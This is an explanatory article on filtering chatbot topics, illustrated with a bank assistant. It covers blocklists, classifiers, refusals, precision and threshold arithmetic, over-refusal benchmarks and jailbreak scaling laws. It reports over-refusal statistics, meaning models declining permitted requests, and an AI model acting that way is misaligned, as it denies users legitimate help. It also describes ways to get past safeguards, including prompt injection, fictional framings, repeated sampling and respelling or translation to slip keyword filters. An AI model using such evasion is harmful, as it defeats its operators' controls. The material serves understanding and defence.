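# Keyword and topic filtering in deployed language models, and why jailbreaks are slow to patch

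## What filters, refusals and jailbreaks are

Topic filtering keeps a chatbot away from certain subjects or limits it to a few permitted ones. Most current chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies restrict them with word lists, written instructions, refusals the model learns in training, and separate programs that check incoming messages and outgoing answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what these safeguards are meant to prevent. According to the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, the word was used before chatbots for removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a device, and it became widely known through Apple's products, on which people could then install software from outside Apple's store.

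Three parties meet in a chatbot. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds a product on it, and the user types. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. (OpenAI's own documents use the word "developer" for the customer who builds on its models, which is to say the deployer.)

Suppose a bank rents a model from a developer and uses it in a website assistant that answers questions about accounts, cards and fees. Customers send the assistant 100,000 messages a day, and it must not give investment advice. The bank and the message count are invented, but the task is an ordinary one.

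### The path of one message

A bank customer asks whether to move her savings into a stock fund. An input filter checks her message before the model's answer can reach her. The crudest kind is a blocklist, which stops any message containing certain words or patterns; the bank's might include "stock fund" and "shares". Another kind is a classifier, a separate model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category, here investment advice. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, a guide to the company's software for such checks, also describes input filters that alter a message, for instance by masking sensitive data. The bank chooses and adjusts the input filter, which checks only the customer's message and not the model's answer.

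OpenAI's *How to use guardrails* describes a chatbot that may talk only about cats and dogs. A second call to a language model checks whether each question is allowed. To save time, the program sends the user's message to the check and the main model at the same time. If the check returns "not allowed", as it does for a user who wants to talk about horses, the program cancels the main call and sends a stock reply. OpenAI reports that some deployers give the check only the latest message, because a long conversation can confuse it. The check can then miss a forbidden topic that is clear only from earlier messages. For example, if the bank's customer has already named two funds and now asks which is better, her latest message doesn't mention investing.

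The main model receives her message together with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer places before the user's messages. In its system prompt, the bank might tell the model to help with accounts, cards and fees and to give no investment advice. Customers normally cannot see these instructions. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI also reserves the right to insert messages that the deployer may not know about. The *Model Spec* ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, then the messages OpenAI adds, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. Quoted documents and web pages have no authority by default. In one example, a user of a recipe app asks for sports news. The model should steer back to cooking, even though the deployer never mentioned sport, because the request goes against the spirit of the deployer's instructions.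 OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the document was revised again in August 2026.

The model itself can also decline a request, which is called a refusal. It learns this behaviour in training, and the developer controls it, so the bank inherits whatever refusals come with the model it rents. Refusals need not be blunt. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's work with ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation, on how its models should respond to people who bring up self-harm, so that the models would not simply refuse to engage.

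A model has little beyond the conversation to judge a request by. The bank's assistant, for example, cannot check a customer's claim that he is a licensed adviser who only wants a second opinion. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that the assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or intent, or what safeguards exist outside the model, and that no training process can cover every case that comes up in real use.

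The output filter examines the answer before the user sees it. It can catch a recommendation that appears only in the answer, such as when a bland question about "making my money work harder" leads the model to recommend a particular fund. In its cats-and-dogs example, OpenAI adds a check that scores each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it recommends particular breeds, and blocks anything at 3 or above. One of the tutorial's three test questions asks for general advice for a new dog owner and is labelled as one that should pass. The answer scored 3, so the user got an apology instead. It's unclear from the printed output whether the answer had named particular breeds or the scorer had made a mistake.

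Suppliers sell this sequence ready-made. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes one service call that runs a message through the input checks, the model and the output checks. It also describes a call that runs only the checks, so a deployer can test a filter without generating answers.

The developer may also run its own filters on the same model, which the bank can't control. Anthropic runs several versions of its Claude models as classifiers during a conversation, each used to detect a particular kind of harm. When one of them flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic's system can immediately add instructions to the system prompt. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer altogether.

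The last layer, account review, happens after the answer has gone out and covers many messages, whereas the earlier layers check one message or one conversation. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries by account, which reveals conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation. Consequences range from a warning to account closure. When a deployer such as the bank sits between the developer and the users, the deployer can tell its customers apart, but the developer receives all their requests as coming from one client. Anthropic advises its business customers to store an identifier with every call. They can also choose to send Anthropic identifiers for individual users, which would help it trace violations more precisely.

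Review cannot take back an answer, but it can cut short a series of attempts. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and so will leave failed attempts behind. It recommends logging enough to spot them, potentially including the model's full input and output. At the bank, forty rewordings of one question from one customer in an hour would stand out in such a log, even if every filter had treated each one as a new message.

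### Rules and questions in one stream of text

A language model has no list of subjects in which a developer could switch off "investments". Speaking to Deutschlandfunk, the technology journalist Eva Wolfangel contrasts classical software, which follows fixed if-then rules, with language models, which developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict the most probable next word. This training doesn't sort knowledge by subject. Much of what the bank's assistant needs to explain interest on a savings account also helps it compare two funds. Anyone who wants it to explain interest but not compare funds has to put that rule into words, train it into the model's behaviour, or enforce it from outside the model.

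A rule written in words has a weakness because the model receives it in the same sequence as the user's messages. The software joins the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new message, adds markers to show who wrote each part, and splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), all of these tokens go through the same attention mechanism, the calculation by which a model relates each piece of text to the others, and nothing built into it separates instructions from data. The bank's ban on investment advice and a customer's plea to set it aside are both input to the same prediction. Wolfangel says the chatbot has to weigh the two afresh each time.

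A similar problem in databases, SQL injection, occurs when a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the visitor's text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent safeguard and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model will process, such as hidden text in a CV telling a recruiter's system to approve the candidate. In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user, and trained refusals have weaknesses of their own, but both kinds of attacker benefit from the lack of a firm boundary between instructions and other text.

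The markers still help. Developers train models to give more weight to text from the system prompt than to text from the user, and David C cites work at Microsoft in which marking off outside material made injection harder. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but says they "do not create a hard security boundary". *LLMON* (2026), which proposes a markup language for prompts, takes a similar view of the usual system and user roles. Its follow-up on post-training tries to make models give the labels more weight. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 4.6 billion tokens of text with explicit tags, including examples in which up to three instructions compete and the tags determine which one applies. This work is promising, but a tendency learned from examples gives weaker protection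 than a database engine that cannot execute the visitor's text.

### Off-topic use, misuse and falsehood

These layers are used for three different jobs, which people often speak of as one. One is keeping the bank's assistant on its subject, which mostly means handling customers who mean no harm. They ask for football scores or a fund tip, and when the assistant declines, they rephrase once or give up. If an off-topic answer gets through, the bank suffers some embarrassment or, if the answer was investment advice, perhaps a complaint to the regulator.

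Keeping dangerous information from a determined person is harder. The bank's assistant runs on a general model that contains a great deal of knowledge no bank needs, and someone may use the chat window as free access to that model, asking for help with a weapon or a fraud. This person treats each refusal as a hint about what to try next, and a thousand failures may not matter to him if the next attempt works.

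A model can give a false answer even when no one is attacking it and the subject is allowed. For example, a customer asks what a transfer abroad costs, a question the assistant is meant to answer, and it names the wrong fee. The question passes the input filter, as it should. The wrong answer also passes the output filter, because that filter checks only whether the text is about investments.

Toolkits and policies reflect the difference. In NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, topic control applies to the incoming message and the course of the conversation, jailbreak protection to the incoming message, and fact checking to the finished answer. OpenAI likewise separates harmful instructions, where doing what the user asked causes the damage, from execution errors, such as giving a wrong medication dosage. Some misses also do more harm than others. OpenAI is willing to let a few breed recommendations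 through in its pet chatbot, since at worst a user chooses an unsuitable dog. For jailbreaks, it suggests a filter that triggers at a very low score.

The jobs can overlap in a single answer. If the bank's assistant recommends a fund and makes up its past returns, a good topic filter will block the whole answer, including the false figure, but it will let through a made-up interest rate on a savings account.

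### Basic terms

| Term | Meaning | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Topic restriction | A rule that a chatbot may discuss only certain subjects, or must avoid certain subjects | "No investment advice" |
| False positive | An allowed message that a filter blocks | A customer asks to close an investment account, and the filter stops him |
| False negative | A forbidden message that a filter lets through | "Where would you put £5,000?" reaches the model |
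| Over-refusal | Declining or blocking a request that the policy allows | The model will not explain what a fixed-rate account is |
| Narrow jailbreak | A jailbreak that unlocks one specific behaviour | A fictional framing draws out fund tips and nothing else |
| Universal jailbreak | One technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests | A framing that works for funds, shares, pensions and currencies alike |
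| Attack success rate | The share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, on which an attack obtains the forbidden content | A tester tries 20 forbidden questions ten times each. If 30 of the 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 15% by attempt; if those successes fall on 12 of the questions, it is 60% by request |
| Safety margin | Harmless requests that the operator deliberately sets a classifier to block, so that fewer harmful ones pass | The filter stops every message about share prices, even a request to define "dividend" |
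| Patch | Any change meant to stop a known jailbreak, whether to a list, a prompt, a classifier or the model | The bank adds a sentence on fictional framings to its system prompt |
| Hallucination | A plausible but false statement that the model presents as fact | The wrong transfer fee |
| Abstention | Answering "I don't know" instead of guessing | The assistant says that it does not have the fee and gives the branch's number |

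The bank and its developer need to know how reliable they can make each layer, both for ordinary customers and against someone who keeps trying to get past it. They also need to know how fast they can close a way through once somebody has found it.

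## Stating what is forbidden and measuring whether a filter works

The bank's rule, "no investment advice", is too vague to test. A filter should allow "What is a bond?", which is a request for a definition, and block "Should I buy this bond?", which is a request for advice. But some banks sell savings accounts called "fixed-rate bonds", and the assistant is there to explain them. Two employees could read the rule and disagree about whether to block a customer who asks if she should open one. Until they agree, nobody can tell whether blocking her message is an error.

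### A rule precise enough to test

A deployer can list the forbidden subjects or the permitted ones. The choice matters most for messages that nobody foresaw. If a bank forbids recommendations of funds, shares and bonds, a question about cryptocurrency gets through until someone adds it to the list. If the bank permits only accounts, cards and fees, the filter blocks that question, but it may also block a customer reporting that her card was stolen in a burglary. A list of permitted subjects suits an assistant with a narrow job. For a general chatbot, nobody could list everything users may ask, so the developer has to list what is forbidden.

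Either list leaves borderline cases, and "answer" and "refuse" are too few labels for them. The newsletter tairc, in *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, adds two more: some requests deserve a limited answer, and some are so ambiguous that the assistant should ask what the user means. The bank might decide its cases like this:

| Message | Decision |
|---|---|
| "What is a bond?" | Answer |
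| "Should I buy this bond?" | Decline |
| "Are bonds safer than shares?" | Explain the general difference, without recommending either to this customer |
| "Is the two-year bond any good?" | Ask whether she means the bank's savings account |

The bank should make these decisions before it sees the filter's results, because afterward it is tempting to call borderline results correct. It can also have two people label the test messages separately. Where they disagree, the rule needs rewording.

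The test messages should include some that look forbidden but aren't. XSTest, a set of test prompts from 2023, contains safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, along with directly contrasting unsafe prompts, according to QCRI, a computing research institute in Qatar. The bank could pair "What does it mean to short a share?" with "Which share should I short?" A filter that checks only for the word "short" would block both or allow both, and so get one wrong.

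### Error rates and the rarity of forbidden messages

Suppose 1% of the bank's 100,000 daily messages ask for investment advice. Its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden messages | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Allowed messages | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,930 | 97,070 | 100,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of forbidden messages that the filter lets through, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The false positive rate is the share of allowed messages that it blocks, 1,980 of 99,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of blocked messages that were forbidden, 950 of 2,930, or 32%. About two thirds of the blocks are mistakes, even though both error rates look small, because allowed messages outnumber forbidden ones by 99 to 1. At that ratio, 2% of the allowed messages is about twice as many as 95% of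 the forbidden ones.

A test with equal numbers of forbidden and allowed messages hides this problem. With 1,000 of each, the same classifier would block 950 forbidden messages and 20 allowed ones, for a precision of 98%. If only 0.1% of real messages were forbidden, precision would drop below 5%. The bank can measure the two error rates on a test set of any mix, but to predict precision it has to know how common forbidden messages are in its own traffic. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the classifier decides 98% of the day's messages correctly, while a filter that never blocked anything would get 99% right.

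The operator of a classifier chooses its decision threshold, the score at which it starts to block. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden messages and blocks more allowed ones. With invented but plausible figures for the bank:

| Threshold | Forbidden messages caught | Allowed messages blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 297 | 73% |
| Middle | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| Low | 990 | 7,920 | 11% |

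If the bank switches from the middle threshold to the low one, it catches 40 more requests for advice but turns away 5,940 more customers with legitimate questions, about 150 for each extra catch. That trade isn't worthwhile for stopping fund tips. An operator guarding against help with weapons may accept it, knowingly blocking harmless messages as a safety margin.

Developers adjust this balance after release and for particular users. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 block fewer harmless uses than those for Fable 5 did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than those for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

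The trade-off applies within a single classifier, but a better classifier can make fewer errors of both kinds, and the same is true of the refusals that models learn in training. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused benign prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across models (r = −0.03), so a model that refuses a lot is not necessarily safe. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%, while Airavata-7B did worse on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. The rates of unsafe answers are less certain than the refusal rates, because the two models used as judges often disagreed about which answers were unsafe.

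### Measuring over-refusal

That comparison used *OR-Bench*, which followed XSTest and was the first large-scale benchmark for over-refusal. It has 80,000 automatically generated prompts, plus a set of toxic prompts to keep models from scoring well by answering everything. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* data, a model earns a point for each sensitive but harmless prompt it answers and each toxic prompt it refuses.

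Current models do well on the oldest of these tests. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Jordan tested six commercial models in August 2026 on the safe prompts from XSTest, the harder part of OR-Bench, and the 2025 set FalseReject. Each model received each prompt once, and a response counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model itself refused.

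| Model | XSTest (250 prompts) | OR-Bench-Hard (1,319) | FalseReject (1,187) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

These percentages exclude prompts that a provider's own classifier stopped before the model finished answering. The exclusion makes little difference for most of the six models, but Anthropic's classifier stopped Opus 5 on a further 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard and 13.0% of FalseReject. The classifier therefore caused nearly three quarters of Opus 5's apparent over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard. A deployer needs to know this before trying to reduce over-refusal, because rewording the system prompt may stop a model from refusing but cannot turn off the provider's classifier.

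None of these figures is a false positive rate for ordinary customers. The harmless prompts in the newer sets were chosen because models tend to refuse them, so a model that refuses 45% of them may still answer nearly everything in normal use. The sets are useful for comparing models and for finding which kinds of harmless request get refused. The bank has to label a sample of its own messages to measure its own false positive rate.

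The gaps are wider in specialist subjects. *RefusalBench* tests models on biological research prompts. Nine of the models refuse at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but they refuse anywhere from 3% (xAI's Grok 4.20) to 91% (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6) of the benign ones. The benchmark's main score, Youden's J, is the refusal rate on dangerous prompts minus the rate on benign ones, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. *Health-ORSC-Bench* covers 31,920 benign health prompts that come close to a forbidden subject, such as self-harm. Of the 30 models tested, those tuned most heavily for safety often refused up to 80% of the hardest benign prompts.

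The method of counting refusals can also change the result. A simple method searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Across all the prompts in Jordan's study, this search counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers as refusals, while the judges counted 20.9%, because the model often opens with an apology and then answers. For Opus 5, the search found fewer refusals than the judges did, 7.0% against 11.5%, because the model declines in a conversational tone that the search misses.

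### What a clean test proves

Suppose the bank sends its classifier 300 forbidden test messages and the classifier blocks them all. Its false negative rate may still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the classifier would have a 99% chance of blocking each message, and the chance of it blocking all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely. The bank can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about 1%. When the classifier misses nothing, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of test messages, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 messages with no misses.

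For the bank, a 1% miss rate would mean up to 10 missed requests for advice a day. If the filter blocks none of 300 allowed test messages, the false positive rate has the same 1% limit, but that means up to 990 customers blocked by mistake each day.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300. Messages the bank used while adjusting the filter don't count, because it tuned the filter to get them right.

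The limit also holds only for messages like those in the test. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on 300 single-message election-related prompts that break its usage policy and 300 that don't. The model declined all the forbidden prompts. It refused 0.17% of the harmless ones when tested without a system prompt, and none on the company's chat site. Anthropic also ran 120 longer conversations, built from twelve scenarios, in which simulated users asked for a little more at each turn. The model responded appropriately in 91% of them. Nobody could have predicted that figure from the single-message results, even though the subject and the model were the same.

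According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), finding no failures in the company's tests of the model's alignment "does not establish reliability across settings". Likewise, a filter that shows no failures in tests may still be unreliable in other settings.

### What happens when someone keeps trying

An attacker can run the same calculation from the other side. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

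1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. A filter that misses one message in a hundred may, by luck, catch all 300 messages in a test, but an attacker with 300 tries would very probably get through it.

Real attempts are not independent or equally likely to succeed. A program from the security company Gray Swan tried prompt injection against Anthropic's models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Opus 4.8 with step-by-step reasoning switched on, 7.03% of the attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the program would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. It did so in 23, and the model withstood all 200 attempts in each of the other 17. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded.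 Under the same assumptions, the program would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in only 13.

The formula overshoots because it uses an average, and requests differ widely in difficulty. If half of all forbidden requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average chance is still 1%. But after 100 tries an attacker has broken only 43% of the requests instead of 63%, and the share can never pass 50%.

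*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026), from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes how fast an attacker's success grows with repeated sampling when requests differ in this way. If the model answers a particular request safely with probability s, the chance that k independent answers are all safe is s^k. The average of s^k over all requests is the share that the attacker has still not broken after k samples. At large k, that share depends on the best-protected requests, those with the highest s.

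If some requests have an s arbitrarily close to 1, the unbroken share shrinks slowly, roughly like C × k^(−ν), where C and ν are constants that depend on the model and the attack. With C = 1 and ν = 0.5, for example, 10% of requests remain unbroken after 100 tries, and halving that share takes another 300. If the attack instead lowers s below some fixed level under 1 for every request, the share shrinks exponentially, with an extra factor of e^(−μk). If that level is 0.99, every 69 further tries at least halve the remaining share.

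Halder and colleagues found both patterns in experiments. They tested open models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, including several from the Llama and OLMo families, on public collections of harmful requests. A small language model, Mistral-7B, judged the answers. Without an attack, success grew slowly with the number of samples. When they added a long text optimised by computer to weaken refusals, growth became exponential. For a stronger commercial model, which they list as GPT-Turbo-4.5, success grew slowly even under attack.

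The experiments did not include extra defences such as classifiers. The theory also assumes that samples are independent draws under unchanged conditions, but a real attacker learns from each refusal, and the operator may close the attacker's account. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponential pattern may be an artefact of small test sets. Either way, a success rate measured on single attempts understates what a persistent attacker can achieve.

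### Average-case and worst-case reliability

Average-case reliability is how often a filter decides correctly on the messages it normally receives. Worst-case reliability is how well it does on the hardest message anyone could send. The bank's classifier misses 5% of requests for advice on average, but a customer who finds a wording it never catches can get every request past it.

The bank can judge its ban on fund tips mainly by how well the filter works on average. The average is much less useful for judging protection against someone determined to extract weapons knowledge, because that person can keep using whichever wording gets past the filter.

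Sampling real traffic gives an estimate of how a filter performs on average, and more samples make it more precise. The worst case can't be estimated this way, because the next attack may work however many have failed. Testers instead give a capable attacker, preferably one who adapts to the defence, a fixed number of attempts and count how many targets are breached at least once, since one success proves that a way through exists. For Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios were breached at least once. When Anthropic switched on additional checks that look for planted instructions, the figures fell to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios. The company calls the test deliberately generous to the attacker, who could practise on the same scenarios beforehand. Outside a test, an attacker usually doesn't know the details of the system.

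## Blocking by keyword

The quickest filter the bank could install is a one-word list. Someone enters "invest" on a settings page, and the software then stops every customer message that contains it. Messaging services and search engines used such filters long before chatbots existed, and some widely used chatbots still use them. They work well for fixed strings, such as card numbers, but poorly for subjects, such as investment.

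### From message to match

The program first normalises the message, converting different ways of writing the same text into one form, because a computer treats "INVEST" and "invest" as different strings. This usually means changing capitals to lowercase, removing accents and invisible characters, and replacing look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "e", with the ordinary letter.

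The program then searches the result for each entry on the list. An entry can be a fixed string or a pattern, such as "sixteen digits, with or without spaces", which matches card numbers that nobody has listed. An entry can also combine words, so that "buy" and "shares" trigger the filter only when both appear.

When part of a message matches, the program can block the whole message, replace the matched part (with asterisks, for example), or let the message through unchanged and flag it for an employee to read later.

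Normalising more aggressively catches more disguised words but also creates accidental matches. Suppose the bank removes all spaces to catch customers who type "i n v e s t". A customer looking for a cash machine in Vesterbro, a district of Copenhagen, now triggers the filter, because "in Vesterbro" becomes "investerbro", which contains "invest".

### Checking an answer as it appears

An output filter can use the same steps, but most chatbots show an answer a few letters at a time while the model generates it, so a listed word may arrive in two pieces, such as "inv" and then "estment". To catch fixed strings, the program only has to hold back the last n − 1 characters until more text arrives, where n is the length of the longest entry. With a twenty-character entry, the delay would be too short to notice. Combinations are harder to catch because their parts may be paragraphs apart. The operator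 must either make the user wait for the whole answer or show text that it may have to remove.

Several Chinese chatbots remove or hide text that has already reached the user's browser. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen during one week in March 2025. They asked each service 80 politically sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each, and decrypted the traffic between their browser and each company's servers. When DeepSeek or Qwen blocked an answer, most of it had usually reached the browser before an error message replaced it. Baidu-Chat sent the complete answer, but the browser displayed only part of it.

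When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the server sent a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content in the output. DeepSeek also blocked its answers to this question, and the researchers attribute the block to the name in the answer.

Removing text after displaying it may be good enough for a bank that doesn't want to leave a fund recommendation on the screen. But it's poor protection for dangerous information, since anyone who records the screen or the network traffic can keep what the server sent.

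### Cheap, predictable and quick to change

Searching for strings takes very little computing power. *Deep Ignorance*, a project by the non-profit research group EleutherAI to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model, filtered more than 400 million training documents. It first searched them for about 6,000 specialist terms. Around 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed, and the rest went on to a classifier. The two stages together added less than 1% to the project's total computation. Anthropic also tried matching a list of names, alongside several kinds of classifier, to find training documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A list suits this work partly because the people who wrote the documents weren't trying to get past a filter.

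A list also gives the same result every time for the same text. At the input stage, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions in all five of Ablove and colleagues' runs. Output blocks were much less consistent. Of the 349 queries that triggered one, only 29 did so in every run. The output filter may be just as consistent as the input filter, but the model words its answer differently each time, so a listed term appears in only some of the answers.

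When a customer complains, a bank employee can look up which entry stopped the message. If the entry is a mistake, the employee can delete it, and the change can take effect within minutes. The bank doesn't have to retrain anything, and the deletion can't affect how the model answers other questions.

The same predictability helps an attacker, who can submit parts of a blocked message and see which ones trigger the filter. Ablove and colleagues did this and found that every question blocked at the input stage contained at least one combination of terms that triggered the filter on its own.

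### Blocking "invest" at the bank

Suppose the bank blocks every message in which the letters "invest" appear in sequence.

| Message | Under the bank's rule | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| "What does it cost to use my card abroad?" | Allowed | Lets it through |
| "Have you finished investigating my stolen card?" | Allowed | Blocks it |
| "I don't want to invest. Which savings account pays most?" | Allowed | Blocks it |
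| "A caller told me to invest £2,000 today. Is it a scam?" | Allowed | Blocks it |
| "Should I invest in shares?" | Forbidden | Blocks it |
| "Is now a good time to buy gold?" | Forbidden | Lets it through |
| "Should I invset in shares?" | Forbidden | Lets it through |
| "Soll ich mein Geld in Aktien anlegen?" (German for "Should I put my money into shares?") | Forbidden | Lets it through |
| "Good idea?", with a photo of a fund brochure | Forbidden | Lets it through |

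The filter blocks three of the four allowed messages and lets through four of the five forbidden ones. Each failure has a different cause. The examples were chosen to show how the filter fails, so these proportions don't indicate how often it fails in practice.

If a bank's filter blocks the string "invest", it also blocks "investigating". Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscene word. Matching whole words avoids it, but the bank then has to list "investing", "investment" and any other forms it wants to catch. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a program has to work out where each word begins and ends before it can match whole words.

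Whole-word matching still blocks the customer who says she doesn't want to invest and the one who reports a suspicious call, because both mention investing, though neither asks for investment advice. Blocking the second message could cost the customer money, since fraudsters often pose as investment advisers and this customer may be about to send one £2,000.

The question about gold is a paraphrase that contains no listed word. The bank could add "gold" to the list, but then the filter would also block customers' questions about gold cards.

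It could also add "invset" or use approximate matching, which also matches words that differ from an entry by a letter or two. But if the list also contains "fund", a one-letter tolerance would block "Where do I find my PIN?"

The model can understand the misspelling and the German because its training text included many typing errors and many languages. If the assistant accepts photos, it can also read the brochure, but the keyword filter checks only typed words.

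To estimate the filter's daily errors, suppose that "invest" appears in 400 of the bank's 1,000 daily requests for advice and in 1,485 of the 99,000 allowed messages, 585 of them only because of words like "investigate". These figures and those for the longer list in the last row are invented.

| Entries | Forbidden messages caught | Allowed messages blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "invest" anywhere in the text | 400 | 1,485 | 21% |
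| "invest", "investing", "investment" and so on, as whole words | 400 | 900 | 31% |
| The same, plus "fund", "share", "stock", "bond", "pension" and their plurals | 700 | 4,950 | 12% |

Whole-word matching wrongly blocks 585 fewer customers than the cruder version and catches every request for advice that the cruder version caught. The longer list catches 300 more of these requests but also blocks another 4,050 allowed messages, because bank customers write about insufficient funds, accounts they share with a partner, fixed-rate bonds and the day their pension arrives. It still misses 300 requests for advice.

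The classifier in the earlier example caught 950 requests and blocked 1,980 allowed messages. These figures are invented, so they can't prove that a classifier is better, but it should be, because it can take the rest of the sentence into account.

### Respelling and translation in practice

Ablove and colleagues also tried to get past the filters of the five Chinese services, using 41 different questions that had triggered an input filter and 197 that had triggered an output filter. They respelled sensitive words in the questions, replaced Chinese characters with others that sound alike, or had the model avoid listed words in its answer. With these methods, which they describe as relatively simple, they eventually got past the filters with every question. This often took several tries and the help of experts on Chinese censorship, so the result doesn't mean that any misspelling works.

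Some blocked questions got through without any respelling when they were asked in another language or script. Kimi blocked "Who is the leader of China?" at the input stage in Simplified Chinese but not in Traditional Chinese. Qwen's input filter stopped two of three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, but those two got a full answer more often than not in either form of Chinese. A keyword list covers only the languages and scripts someone has written entries for, and it may cover some better than others.

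### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the chatbot could not say "David Mayer". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, ChatGPT would start to answer "Who is David Mayer?", break off, erase what it had written and show an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that any prompt containing the name ended the chat. A filter on the output alone could have caused this, because answers often repeat names from the question.

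The AI Incident Database's *David Mayer* entry lists six names that triggered errors: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza. It attributes the errors to hard-coded filters meant to prevent harmful or defamatory statements about particular people.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name "David Mayer" and kept it out of responses. The company unblocked that name within days, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still produced an error.

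If the aim was to keep the model from making up accusations about these people, the filter probably worked, because the answer stopped at the name. But it also blocked accurate answers and affected everyone who shared a blocked name. Outsiders couldn't work out the rule behind the list either. Another press report in the AI Incident Database found that ChatGPT handled the name of Mark Walters normally, even though he had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. OpenAI's staff could presumably have looked up an entry quickly, while users had to find the blocked names by trial and error.

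### China's keyword rules

China has a national standard that says how long a keyword list should be. GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, covers generative AI services offered to the public. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The standard tells providers to check what users type with keywords, classifiers and other means, and to suspend service to users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" information. An appendix headed "for reference" gives these figures:

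| | Minimum size | Updated at least | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | Weekly | None given |
| Questions for testing what the model generates | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly | At most 5% refused |

The keywords must cover 17 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion to discrimination by occupation. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each of the two sets for the refusal tests.

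A provider could not pass both refusal tests by blocking every politically sensitive word. The subjects of the questions a model should answer include China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". These questions are likely to share much of their vocabulary with the ones it should refuse, as the safe prompts in XSTest do with the unsafe ones. Even with 10,000 keywords, the provider would need another way to tell the two sets apart.

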